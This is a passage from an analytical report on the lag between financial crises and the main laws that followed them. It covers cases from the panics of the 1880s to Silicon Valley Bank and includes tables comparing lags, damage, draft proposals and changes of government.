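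Regulators have still not finished the incentive-pay rule. Section 956 of the act gave them nine months to ban bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial firms with at least $1 billion in assets. *Dodd-Frank Needs 3 Big Things to Be Finished*, in The Nation, attributes part of the delay to the need for several agencies to write the rule together. They proposed a version in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016, which would have made the largest banks hold back at least 60 per cent of top executives' bonuses for four years. Four of the six agencies proposed it again in 2024, without the Federal Reserve and the SEC. *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a law blog post, reported in September that the rule had moved to the government's list of long-term projects. The SEC's large-trader rule was slow because Congress set no deadline, but the agencies missed the deadline for this one by more than 14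 years without penalty.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's first law after Northern Rock, in February 2008, let the government nationalize failing banks, and the Treasury used it at once to take over Northern Rock. Those powers were due to lapse after a year, so Parliament had to replace them. It passed the Banking Act 2009, Britain's main statute on the crisis, on 12 February 2009, nine days before the deadline and 17 months after the run on Northern Rock. The act gave the Bank of England permanent powers to take over a failing bank, sell it or transfer its deposits to another one, and made the Bank responsible for overseeing payment systems. An expiry date had also kept attention on reform after the panic of 1907, but the American stopgap law ran for six years.

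The larger British reform took much longer. In 2010 the government asked a commission under the economist John Vickers whether to break up the big banks. The commission recommended ring-fencing, which puts ordinary deposits in a legally separate company barred from most kinds of trading. Parliament enacted this in December 2013, and banks with more than £25 billion in retail deposits had to comply from 1 January 2019, more than 11 years after Northern Rock. The Glass-Steagall Act had given American firms one year to make a more drastic separation. The long notice made the British change less disruptive, but it also gave later governments time to reconsider it. In 2025 the government raised the threshold to £35 billion.

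In March 2009 the European Union (EU) raised the minimum deposit insurance required of member states. Like the higher American limit, this was an emergency step to calm depositors. In September 2009, 12 months after Lehman failed, an EU law required credit rating agencies to register and submit to supervision. The agencies had given high grades to bad mortgage securities. The law counts as the EU's main statute because it changed what an industry had to do. A larger reform followed in November 2010, when the EU created three authorities to coordinate national supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, and a board to watch for risks to the financial system as a whole. All four opened in January 2011. The European Central Bank began directly supervising the biggest eurozone banks in 2014, but governments had agreed on this in 2012 to contain a different crisis, the panic over their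 own debts.

### Basel III, sixteen years on

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on international minimum levels of bank capital, which each country then has to write into its own rules. The committee's governing body agreed on the core of the third version of this standard, Basel III, in September 2010, two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

Basel III raised the minimum of the best kind of capital, mainly money from shareholders, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Risk weights make safer assets count for less. If a bank has $100 million in business loans weighted at 100 per cent and $100 million in mortgages weighted at 50 per cent, its risk-weighted assets are $150 million. The minimum and the buffer together come to 7 per cent, so the bank needs $10.5 million of this capital. The weights therefore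 matter as much as the percentage, and large banks could calculate many of them with their own models. In 2017 the committee agreed to limit the use of these models, but American regulators have still not adopted this last part of Basel III.

They had adopted most of the rest in 2013. Their first proposal for the last part, in 2023, would have raised capital requirements by 16 per cent for the affected banks, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9 per cent for the largest, according to *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), from EconoTimes. Opposition from Congress and the banks blocked the 2023 version, which went well beyond the international agreement, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). On 19 March 2026 regulators replaced it with proposals that the Chinese financial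 news site CFi (2026) estimates would lower requirements by about 5 per cent.

The Federal Reserve Board is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December 2026, and they would phase in over five years for the largest banks (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). If they pass, the last part of the American response will arrive 219 months after Lehman's collapse, and it will reduce the capital that banks must hold. A lag measured to the end of implementation can therefore end with a weaker rule than people first expected.

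### The rollback

Congress began loosening Dodd-Frank before agencies had finished carrying it out. In 2017 the House voted to repeal large parts of the act, including the Volcker rule, but the bill died in the Senate. A narrower bill passed with votes from both parties, 67 to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House, according to JD Supra. Trump signed it on 24 May 2018, 94 months after Dodd-Frank became law. It raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, which left out Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. *After A Decade, What Is Settled About Dodd-Frank?* records that agencies then narrowed several of their own rules over dissents from some of their members.

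The loosening sped up in 2025, when regulators relaxed a leverage rule that requires the largest banks to hold capital as a share of their total exposure, regardless of risk. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 to average each bank's stress-test results over two years and to take public comment on its models and scenarios (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The same month, regulators let banks with less than $6 billion in assets, double the previous limit, qualify for an examination every 18 months, China's *Securities Times* (2026) reported.

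Supporters argue that the rules became too heavy and too uncertain. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, says the capital framework would remain robust and that the largest banks must now calculate their requirements in two different ways. She adds that lenders outside the banking system, which do not face the same capital rules, keep taking a larger share of lending, according to Mondaq. If strict rules push risky loans out of banks, regulators lose sight of them. Americans for Tax Reform says the old leverage rule was harsher than its foreign equivalents and affected trading and the supply of credit. Greg Baer, who heads a lobby for large banks, said in prepared remarks that finishing the proposals would end "almost a decade of uncertainty", Dodd Frank Update reported. That complaint is fair, but the banks prolonged the uncertainty by campaigning against the 2023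 version.

Opponents think this is how crises begin. Dennis Kelleher of the advocacy group Better Markets told a House committee in 2025 that earlier deregulation led directly to the 2008 crash, which he says cost the country more than $20 trillion. Barr, who led the 2023 capital proposal as Bowman's predecessor, argues more cautiously that rules weakened or failed to keep up with new risks before the Depression, the savings and loan crisis and 2008. In a boom, he says, memories of the last crisis fade, rules start to look like needless costs, and lobbying gets easier.

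Barr chose three disasters and looked backwards, so his examples leave out any period when regulators relaxed rules and no disaster followed. His better evidence is that during the Depression, banks failed less often in states with stronger rules, such as higher capital requirements. This supports keeping capital high more than it supports keeping every rule, and Barr allows that some rules deserve repeal. Large banks also got through the sudden shock of the 2020 pandemic under the post-2008 rules, but huge public support for the economy makes it hard to say how much the extra capital contributed.

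### The lags

The table below counts months from Lehman for the American, EU and Basel measures and from Northern Rock for the British ones. A dash means the measure has no set of rules for which to calculate a halfway point. The last column gives a minimum for the incentive-pay rule because it was still unfinished in September 2025.

| Measure | To the statute or agreement | To half the rules | To the last rules |
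|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, all rules | 22 | 65 at most (final, not all in force) | 232 at the earliest |
| Volcker rule | 22 | – | 82 |
| Swaps rules | 22 | 54 (first required clearing) | 168 (last phase of collateral rules) |
| Incentive-pay rule | 22 | – | more than 204 |
| Basel III in the United States | 24 | – | 219 if the December 2026 vote passes, plus a five-year phase-in |
| Britain: Banking Act 2009 | 17 | – | 17 |
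| Britain: ring-fencing | 75 | – | 136 |
| EU: law on rating agencies | 12 | – | not counted |
| EU: new supervisory authorities | 26 | – | 28 (authorities open) |

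## Other crises, including those that brought no major law

The crises of 1907, 1929, 1987 and 2008 all led to main statutes, which is partly why people remember them. Of the nine other American cases below, Congress passed a main statute in direct response to only two, one after eight months and the other after more than four years. The other seven are censored cases, and counting them lengthens the median lag.

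### The panics of 1884, 1890 and 1893

Grant and Ward, a New York brokerage in which former US president Ulysses S. Grant was a partner, failed on 6 May 1884 and caused the Marine National Bank to fail too. A week later depositors learned that the president of another bank had embezzled about $3 million and fled to Canada. On 14 May a run closed the Metropolitan National Bank after a false rumour that its president was speculating with the bank's money. Banks in neighbouring states had deposits at the Metropolitan, so its closure raised doubts about them too.

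The New York Clearing House agreed that day to lend to its members, using loan certificates as it had in 1873. According to the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, part of a Yale archive on how authorities have fought financial crises, the Clearing House issued $24.9 million of them in about three weeks, including $7 million to the Metropolitan. Its examiners had judged the Metropolitan sound enough to reopen, but the bank was insolvent within a month. By then the panic had subsided, and New York's banks had kept paying out cash throughout.

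The panic of 1890 followed a similar course. The brokerage Decker, Howell and Company failed on 11 November, leaving its bank, the Bank of North America, $900,000 short of what it owed other members of the Clearing House. J. P. Morgan and eight other bankers lent the bank $100,000 each that day, and the Clearing House began issuing certificates the next day. Wicker counts 18 bank failures, compared with 42 in 1884. The Treasury had also spent $99 million buying back government bonds between July and the start of November, which put cash into the banks. The New Bagehot Project notes that some historians give these purchases more credit than the certificates. However, the Treasury had used up most of its surplus before Decker, Howell failed.

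Neither panic led to a banking law. The most likely reason is that the banks had rescued each other and depositors could still get their money, so few people outside finance had reason to complain to Congress. Wicker calls both episodes only "incipient panics" because the Clearing House stopped them early. Leaving them out of a forecast for that reason would exclude cases in which a successful rescue seems to have weakened the demand for reform.

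The panic of 1893 was far worse. Share prices collapsed on 5 May, and by August 503 banks had failed, about one in 24 nationwide. The trouble began in the Midwest and West, where the Clearing House did not operate. Frightened country banks then withdrew their reserves from New York, as they had in 1873, until the New York banks restricted payments in early August. Wicker reports that over 90 per cent of the suspended banks in Kansas City and in Portland, Oregon, had been solvent when the runs began, which suggests that a lender of last resort could have saved many of them.

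Congress did pass a law that year, but it concerned the currency and changed nothing for the banks. Under an act of 1890, the Treasury had to buy silver every month and pay with notes that holders could exchange for gold. According to ProQuest's *53rd Congress*, investors bought silver on the market, exchanged it for undervalued gold, and sold the gold at a profit. The Treasury's gold reserve fell from $190 million in 1890 to about $100 million, and people began to doubt that the country could stay on the gold standard. Congress ended the silver purchases in November 1893, six months after the crash, which may have helped restore confidence in the dollar.

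The American Bankers Association, the Treasury secretary and the regulator of national banks proposed banking reforms, and Congress held hearings but acted on none of them. Livingston's *Banking Reform and the Emergence of a Corporate-Industrial Economy, 1894-1910* attributes the delay partly to the fight over whether silver should back the dollar alongside gold, which dominated politics from 1895 until 1900. Supporters of banking reform were also divided. Edward Atkinson, a businessman who wrote on economics, said in 1895 that they were "at present unable to act together", and thought older businessmen feared a return to the disorderly banking of the years before the Civil War.

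Businesses learned to organize from the silver fight. A convention in Indianapolis recruited 97,000 correspondents across the country to press for gold, and Congress passed the Gold Standard Act on 14 March 1900, 82 months after the crash. The act also encouraged new national banks in rural districts, which its drafters hoped would reduce the autumn drain of cash from New York. The number of banks grew, but country banks kept sending spare money to New York and also began lending directly to the stock market. The act doesn't count as a main statute for the panic because it settled an older argument about money and didn't fix the weakness in the banks' reserves.

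There were more panics than these three. Richardson and Sablik count eight in New York between 1863 and 1913, including small ones in 1899, 1901 and 1908, and there were regional panics in 1896, 1903 and 1905. Only the panic of 1907 led to national banking reform. Including all the others would make new laws look like a rare response to panics, but many of them did little harm, and a forecaster interested in severe crises can reasonably leave out the smallest.

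### The savings and loan failures

Savings and loans were lenders that used deposits to make fixed-rate mortgages lasting decades. When interest rates soared around 1980, a lender earning 6 per cent on its old mortgages might have to pay depositors 10 per cent. Many became insolvent. According to the Macmillan textbook, political interference from Congress kept them open when regulators would quickly have shut a comparable bank. Regulators were also short of money. In 1983, by one estimate, paying off the depositors of the insolvent lenders would have cost about $25 billion, and the federal fund that insured the deposits had about $6 billion.

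Leaving insolvent lenders open was expensive because it encouraged their owners to gamble. Suppose a lender owes insured depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. Closing it now costs the insurance fund $5 million. If it stays open, it can offer high interest rates, attract another $50 million in deposits and put the money into a risky property project with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $25 million. If the project succeeds, the owners end up with $5 million instead of nothing. If it fails, the fund must cover a $30 million shortfall. Staying open therefore raises the fund's expected cost from $5 million to $15 million. Depositors have no reason to withdraw their money, because the government guarantees it.

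The problem became impossible to hide in Ohio, where some lenders had private rather than federal deposit insurance. Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati suffered heavy losses when a Florida securities dealer collapsed in March 1985. Its depositors rushed to withdraw their money, the private insurer could not cover the losses, and the run spread to other lenders with the same insurer. On 15 March Governor Richard Celeste closed all of them, about 70. Within days the state legislature passed a law allowing them to reopen if they qualified for federal insurance. The law protected Ohio depositors by moving more lenders into a federal fund that was running out of money.

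Congress first acted in August 1987, 29 months after the Ohio closures. It let the federal fund raise $10.8 billion, far too little, and told regulators to be patient with struggling lenders in depressed regions. The 1987 law changed some rules for other kinds of bank, but it mostly funded further delay in dealing with savings and loans, so it does not count as the main statute.

Neither presidential candidate said much about the problem in 1988, when an honest answer would have included a large cost to taxpayers. George H. W. Bush proposed a rescue 17 days after taking office and signed the main statute on 9 August 1989, 53 months after the Ohio closures. The law abolished the old regulator, moved its supervisory work to a new Treasury office, required savings and loans to hold at least as much capital as national banks, and created an agency to sell the assets of failed lenders.

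According to Macmillan, the government closed more than 1,000 savings and loans between 1986 and 1995, which cost taxpayers over $124 billion. That is about five times the 1983 estimate. Delay does not explain the whole difference, because some of the lenders that failed later were still solvent in 1983, and falling property prices would have bankrupted some of them even without the delay.

The Ohio run came several years after the crisis began. Counting from the first wave of insolvencies, around 1981, gives a lag of about eight years. The Ohio run is a better starting point because it was the first dated event that made the danger plain to the public, but using it leaves out the most expensive part of the delay.

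### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment firm for wealthy clients, and two of its partners had won the Nobel Prize in economics. It had about $125 billion in assets, almost all bought with borrowed money, and less than $5 billion from its investors. A 4 per cent fall in the value of its assets would therefore wipe out the investors. Macmillan explains that the fund's computer models had not allowed for the financial crises in Asia in 1997 and Russia in 1998. As prices fell, the fund had to sell, and its holdings were so large that each sale pushed prices down further and caused losses at other firms.

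On 23 September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's main creditors, and 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in $3.625 billion and take it over. The government spent nothing. The firms sold the fund's assets gradually and made a small profit, but the original investors lost nearly everything.

The first law after the rescue limited regulation. That May, CFTC chair Brooksley Born had asked whether privately traded derivatives, which the fund relied on heavily, needed new rules. In October, a month after the rescue, Congress barred the CFTC from regulating them for about six months. In December 2000 it permanently exempted most of them, and AIG later used this exemption.

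The Working Group on Financial Markets, which Reagan had set up after the 1987 crash, investigated and recommended in April 1999 that hedge funds disclose more about their finances and that banks lend to them more carefully. It did not propose supervising the funds directly. A House bill to make the largest funds report on their finances never became law. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, warned that strict American rules would drive hedge funds abroad, which was a serious objection because they could move more easily than banks. The rescue had also worked, as in 1884 and 1890, and a booming stock market soon made the episode look minor.

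Congress did not require most hedge fund advisers to register with the SEC until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which responded to a later crisis. The lag after the rescue is therefore at least 119 months, counting to Lehman's failure.

### Enron and WorldCom

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years and kept debts off its books by placing them in partnerships that its executives ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron in 2000 for other work than for the audit, which gave it a reason not to offend the client.

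The Enron case differs from the others in this record. There was no run on the banks, and it counts as a financial crisis only because it was the first of several accounting scandals during a steep fall in share prices. It also led to the fastest main statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

The timing depended on a second scandal. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. Senator Paul Sarbanes's tougher version left the Senate Banking Committee on 18 June by 17 votes to 4, but accountants and many Republicans still opposed it. On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had booked $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. This had inflated its profits, because a firm deducts running costs immediately but spreads the cost of an investment over many years.

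The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0 on 15 July, WorldCom went bankrupt on 21 July, and four days later both chambers approved the final text with only three votes against. After Enron, Congress had taken nearly seven months to produce a committee bill, which might have stalled. With midterm elections four months away, the bill became law 35 days after the WorldCom scandal broke. Without WorldCom, Congress might still have passed something, but probably later and closer to the House bill.

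The act created a board to oversee auditors, who had largely policed themselves, and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audited. Chief executives had to vouch personally for their companies' accounts. Companies had to test their internal controls, the checks that catch errors and fraud, and have an auditor review the results. Romano, who regards the act as a legislative failure, points out in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that its main corporate rules were proposals that reformers had advocated for some time. That helps explain how Congress could finish a 66-page law so quickly.

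Some of the act took effect almost immediately. The SEC's rules on executives' certifications were in force by the end of August 2002. Large companies had to report on their internal controls for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004, 27 months after the act. The smallest companies never had to have an auditor review those controls, because regulators kept postponing the requirement until Congress exempted them in 2010.

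### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. Some shares in large companies traded at a cent each. The circuit breakers introduced after 1987 did not trigger, because the market as a whole had not fallen quite far enough.

The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, called the heads of the exchanges to Washington four days later. On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the SEC approved exchange rules that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The official report followed in September and described how one fund had used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of index futures, and how high-speed traders had then passed the contracts back and forth as prices fell. From 2013 the exchanges replaced the pauses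 with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent price.

Other reforms took longer. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single record of every order in the stock market. Investigators had lacked such a record after the crashes of 1987 and 2010. Firms began reporting to it in June 2020, ten years after the 2010 crash.

Congress passed no law in response. It was already finishing the Dodd-Frank Act, which Obama signed 11 weeks later, and the SEC and the exchanges already had the powers they needed. Prices also recovered the same day, so most investors lost nothing. The case is censored at 198 months, but that lag is a poor measure of how fast officials moved, because the first new rules arrived faster than after any other crash in this record.

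### FTX and the stablecoin law

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm borrow billions of dollars of customers' money, so the exchange did not have the money when customers asked for it back.

After FTX went bankrupt, few legislators wanted to be associated with the bill that had looked most likely to bring crypto exchanges under federal supervision. The bill would have put the CFTC in charge of much of the market, and Bankman-Fried had been its best-known supporter in the industry.

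Congress did pass a different law, the GENIUS Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 18 July 2025, 32 months after the bankruptcy. It covers stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually a dollar. An issuer must hold at least a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, and publish its holdings each month. The rules address the kind of run in the worked example of a bank panic, because an issuer with only cash and short-term debt can repay everyone without selling long-term loans cheaply.

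The act would not have stopped FTX from lending out its customers' money. It responded more closely to the May 2022 collapse of TerraUSD, a stablecoin without dollar reserves, which gives a lag of 38 months. House members were already negotiating over stablecoins before FTX failed, and much of the industry wanted the law because clear legal standing would help it attract customers. The act was therefore at most a partial response.

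Even that part was unfinished in autumn 2026. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in September that the association was pressing the regulator of national banks to seek public comment on applications from non-bank issuers. The association also wanted Congress to close what it called a loophole that let stablecoin holders earn interest, because banks fear losing deposits to stablecoins. The act takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest.

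The rules for exchanges were in a separate bill, the CLARITY Act, which passed the House in July 2025. A year later, the ethics terms still fell short of what Senate Democrats wanted, and banks had rejected the wording on stablecoin interest (Williams, 2026, *Senate Republicans release latest crypto bill language*). The bill failed on 15 September 2026, which probably ended its chances in the current Congress (Williams, 2026, *What comes next for banks in a post-CLARITY Congress*). FTX is therefore a censored case, with a lag of at least 48 months. Counting the stablecoin law as the response to FTX would give a lag of 32 months.

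### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, betting that interest rates would stay low, according to Fortune (2023). Rates rose and the bonds lost value. Most of the deposits belonged to technology companies and were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed on 12 March, and the government promised to protect every deposit at both banks, whatever its size. First Republic failed on 1 May. The three failures were the second, third and fourth largest in American banking history by assets, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *One Year after Silicon Valley Bank’s Collapse, Not Much Has Changed* (2024).

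Legislators filed bills and planned hearings within days, but Democrats and Republicans blamed each other (Freking, 2023, *The SVB blame game is infecting Capitol Hill*). Many Democrats blamed the 2018 loosening of Dodd-Frank, while Republicans tended to blame the supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found fault with both. On 30 March, President Joe Biden asked the regulators to tighten the rules under existing law, Fortune reported, but banks and legislators blocked the main proposal that followed, the 2023 capital plan.

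Some of the proposals had support from both parties. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for a bill to penalize the executives of failed banks, but the full Senate never voted on it. On the third anniversary of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, senators from both parties reintroduced a similar bill, which would make such executives repay part of their earnings (Senator Ruben Gallego's office, *Bill reintroduction comes three years after Silicon Valley Bank’s failure*, 2026). The same day, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained in a letter that the Federal Reserve had still not held the bank's executives accountable. Ten days later, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said it had hired outsiders to review the failure again (Schroeder, *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, 2026).

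The deposit insurance limit has not changed either. In May 2023 the FDIC suggested higher coverage for the accounts businesses use to pay wages and bills, which would need a new law. Wack (2026) reported in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* that the limit was still $250,000 in September 2026 and that some community banks were planning to sell extra coverage themselves.

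Congress did make one relevant change in July 2026, when a housing law gave small banks more room to use reciprocal deposits. If a company deposits $1 million, its bank can keep $250,000, place $250,000 at each of three other banks and take the same amounts from their customers in return. Every dollar is then insured, and no bank loses funding. Williams (2026), in *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package*, expected the change to help small banks compete for large corporate and municipal customers. Ludwig (2026), in *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks*, welcomed it but said it should not replace broader work on protecting depositors. Ludwig, a former bank regulator, co-founded a company that runs such swaps, so his support for the change is less persuasive than his caveat.

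The provision addresses the kind of deposit that fled Silicon Valley Bank, but it only gives banks an option and does not change who supervises them or what they must do. Like the emergency currency law of 1908, it therefore does not count as a main statute. The House also passed a package of bank deregulation in July 2026, which needed 60 votes in the Senate (Williams, 2026, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*). By December 2026 the lag was at least 44 months, twice the wait for Dodd-Frank after Lehman.

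The government's quick promise to protect depositors probably reduced the pressure on Congress to act. The failures were large, but few depositors lost money and no deep recession followed.

### The nine cases together

The table gives lags in months from each trigger. For the first three cases, the count stops in October 1907, when the panic that led to the creation of the Federal Reserve began. For Long-Term Capital Management, it stops at Lehman's failure. For the flash crash, FTX and Silicon Valley Bank, it stops on 5 December 2026.

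| Crisis | Trigger | Quickest notable response | Main statute | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic of 1884 | Grant and Ward fails, 6 May 1884 | Clearing House loans, 9 days | None | At least 281 |
| Panic of 1890 | Decker, Howell fails, 11 November 1890 | Bankers' loans, same day | None | At least 203 |
| Panic of 1893 | Share prices collapse, 5 May 1893 | End of silver purchases, 6 months | None | At least 173 |
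| Savings and loans | Ohio closures, 15 March 1985 | Ohio reopening law, within days | Law of August 1989 | 53 |
| Long-Term Capital Management | Private rescue, 23 September 1998 | Official report, 7 months | None | At least 119 |
| Enron | Bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | House bill, 5 months | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 |
| Flash crash | Price plunge, 6 May 2010 | Pauses in single shares, 35 days | None | At least 198 |
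| FTX | Bankruptcy, 11 November 2022 | Stablecoin law, 32 months (partial) | None for exchanges | At least 48 |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Failure, 10 March 2023 | Guarantee of all deposits, 2 days | None | At least 44 |

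## What predicted a faster or slower response

Ten of the eighteen American, British and German crises in this record led to a main statute, after waits of 8 to 134 months. The other eight had not led to one by the time counting stopped. Five things might explain the difference: how much damage the crisis did, whether an official agency already supervised the firms involved, whether a detailed proposal already existed when the crisis began, whether a different party took power, and what the industry wanted.

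In the table, damage is heavy if a deep recession followed, or if many savers, investors or taxpayers lost money or access to it. A change of governing party counts if it came before the law, or before counting stopped if there was no law. The European Union is missing because it has no governing party.

| Crisis | Lag in months | Damage | Existing agency | Draft at hand | Change of party | Industry's position |
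|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 2001 | 8 | Heavy | Partly | Yes | No | Accountants opposed |
| City of Glasgow Bank, 1878 | 10 | Heavy | No | Yes | No | In favour |
| Northern Rock, 2007 | 17 | Heavy | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Lehman, 2008 | 22 | Heavy | Partly | No | Yes | Mostly opposed |
| Banking panic of 1930 | 31 | Heavy | Partly | Partly | Yes | Split |
| Crash of 1987 | 36 | Light | Yes | No | No | Split |
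| Crash of 1929 | 43 | Heavy | No | Partly | Yes | Opposed |
| Savings and loans, 1985 | 53 | Heavy | Yes | No | No | Opposed |
| Panic of 1907 | 74 | Heavy | States only | No | Yes | In favour, on its own terms |
| German crash of 1873 | 134 | Heavy | No | No | Not applicable | Little to gain |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | At least 44 | Light | Yes | No | Yes | Opposed |
| FTX, 2022 | At least 48 | Heavy | No | Yes | Yes | Split |
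| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | At least 119 | Light | No | No | Yes | Able to move abroad |
| Panic of 1893 | At least 173 | Heavy | Yes | No | Yes | Split |
| Flash crash, 2010 | At least 198 | Light | Yes | No | Yes | Cooperative |
| Panics of 1884 and 1890 | At least 281 and 203 | Light | Yes | No | Yes | Not organized |
| American panic of 1873 | At least 409 | Heavy | Yes | No | Yes | Not organized |

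### Damage, agencies and drafts

Heavy damage made a law much more likely. Nine of the twelve heavy crises led to one, compared with one of the six light crises, and that law, the Market Reform Act of 1990, was modest. Damage explains speed less well. Congress took 53 months to pass the main statute after the savings and loan failures, which cost taxpayers over $124 billion, but eight months after Enron, whose losses fell mainly on shareholders.

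Dagher found a related pattern after 2008, using World Bank surveys of bank rules in about a hundred countries between 2001 and 2011. Among countries that had banking crises, each extra 10 per cent of GDP spent on rescues was associated with about one more point on an index of capital rules and 2.6 more points on an index of supervisors' powers. But Dagher estimates that a rescue had to cost about 30 per cent of GDP before a country tightened its capital rules more than a similar country with no crisis. That threshold is uncertain because the estimates behind it are imprecise. Some countries with very expensive rescues, such as Ireland, were also borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, and the conditions on its loans may explain some of the tightening. The surveys also measure how far countries had tightened their rules by 2011, not how soon they did so.

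An agency with suitable powers can produce new rules quickly, and this may make a statute less likely. The SEC approved trading pauses 35 days after the flash crash, and Congress never passed a law. Where an agency already supervised the firms, three of nine crises led to a main statute, compared with seven of the other nine. However, four of the crises with an agency were American panics of the nineteenth century, when the regulator of national banks could inspect a bank but not lend to it, so having a regulator did not make reform unnecessary. Without those four, the figure is three of five, too close to seven of nine to mean much.

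An existing draft is a more plausible predictor of a fast response. The two fastest laws, which followed the collapses of Enron and the City of Glasgow Bank, both relied on ideas that were already in circulation. The four laws that already had at least a partial draft took 8, 10, 31 and 43 months, and the six without one took between 17 and 134. FTX is the exception, because the firm's collapse also discredited the draft.

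### Waiting for a new government

Presidents who had taken office since the crisis signed six of the American laws. For each of these laws, the next table gives the months from the crisis to the president's inauguration and from the inauguration to the signing.

| Crisis | From the crisis to the inauguration | From the inauguration to the law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic of 1907 | 64 | 10 | 74 |
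| Crash of 1929 | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Banking panic of 1930 | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Savings and loans, 1985 | 46 | 7 | 53 |
| Crash of 1987 | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Lehman, 2008 | 4 | 18 | 22 |

The total lags range from 22 to 74 months, but the lags from the inauguration of the president who signed the law range only from 3 to 21. Some of the difference arises because any later starting point gives a shorter lag. Choosing the president who signed also shortens the lags by skipping earlier presidents who took office after the crisis. William Howard Taft took office 16 months after the panic of 1907 and left four years later without a banking law. Counting from Taft, the first new president after the panic, gives 58 months instead of 10.

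The crash of 1987 and Enron are harder for the theory to explain. George H. W. Bush succeeded a president of his own party in 1989, and the Market Reform Act took another 21 months, the longest such wait in the table. George W. Bush had been president for ten months when Enron failed, and he signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act eight months later. Both British laws also came from the party that had been in power when the bank failed. New governments have also often done nothing. The Republicans won Congress in 1894 and the presidency in 1896 but left the weakness behind the panic of 1893 in place. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and 22 months later there was still no main statute on Silicon Valley Bank.

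A new government seems to help most when a bill is already written but blocked, as the Glass and Steagall bills were in 1933. A lag measured from the inauguration can therefore look short because it leaves out years of earlier work. Barack Obama's Treasury, by contrast, had no plan until five months after he took office.

The election calendar matters even without a change of party. According to *Political Fortunes*, a 2010 essay by McCarty, Poole and colleagues, incumbents in both parties delayed the savings and loan rescue until after the 1988 election because they feared voters would see it as a bailout. The essay also argues that fixed terms may have made the Depression worse, since a prime minister in a parliamentary system would probably not have lasted as long as Herbert Hoover did.

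The size of the majority may matter more than whether it is new. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* compares the Congresses that passed important banking laws during or after crises with those that passed them in ordinary times. The crisis laws tended to come from large, united House majorities that could act without the other party. The 1933 and 2010 laws fit this pattern, but the response to Enron does not, since the Senate passed the bill that followed 97 to 0.

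Changes of government are so common after serious crises that they can hardly predict whether the response will be fast or slow. Dagher reviewed ten famous booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's housing crash, and found that the politicians or parties in office lost power after all but one. Japan's Liberal Democrats, who had governed since 1955, were among those who lost power. But Dagher chose the most spectacular cases, and voters are probably more forgiving after milder ones. American voters kept the Republicans in the White House a year after the crash of 1987.

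### Crashes, scandals and inventions

New technology has been a poor predictor of financial laws, but crashes have led to them. Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* reviews 300 years of English and American history. Speculators were among the first to use express stagecoaches, the telegraph and the telephone, but no burst of regulation followed any of these. Parliament considered new rules on share trading six times between the early 1720s and 1773, always after a sustained fall in prices. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, the year of a crash.

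Banner argues that the public has always suspected speculators of cheating, but tolerates them while prices are rising because too many people are making money. A crash ends that tolerance. This is plausible, but Banner mostly starts from laws and looks back for crashes, so his evidence can't show how often a crash led to a law. He calls the link between crashes and new laws a general trend and acknowledges exceptions in both directions.

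Working backwards also makes it easy to get the order of events wrong. Dagher treats the Bubble Act, which restricted the formation of British companies, as a response to the South Sea crash of 1720. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, point out that Parliament passed the act in June, before the bubble burst in September and October.

Their own study tests statistically whether scandals come before regulation. They searched newspapers and other sources in 26 countries for corporate scandals and new rules on accounting and investor protection, and found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations between 1800 and 2015. After allowing for each country's recent regulations, income and inflation, they found that a new regulation was more likely after scandals in the previous three years. The pattern was statistically significant in 14 of the 26 countries when each was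 analysed separately.

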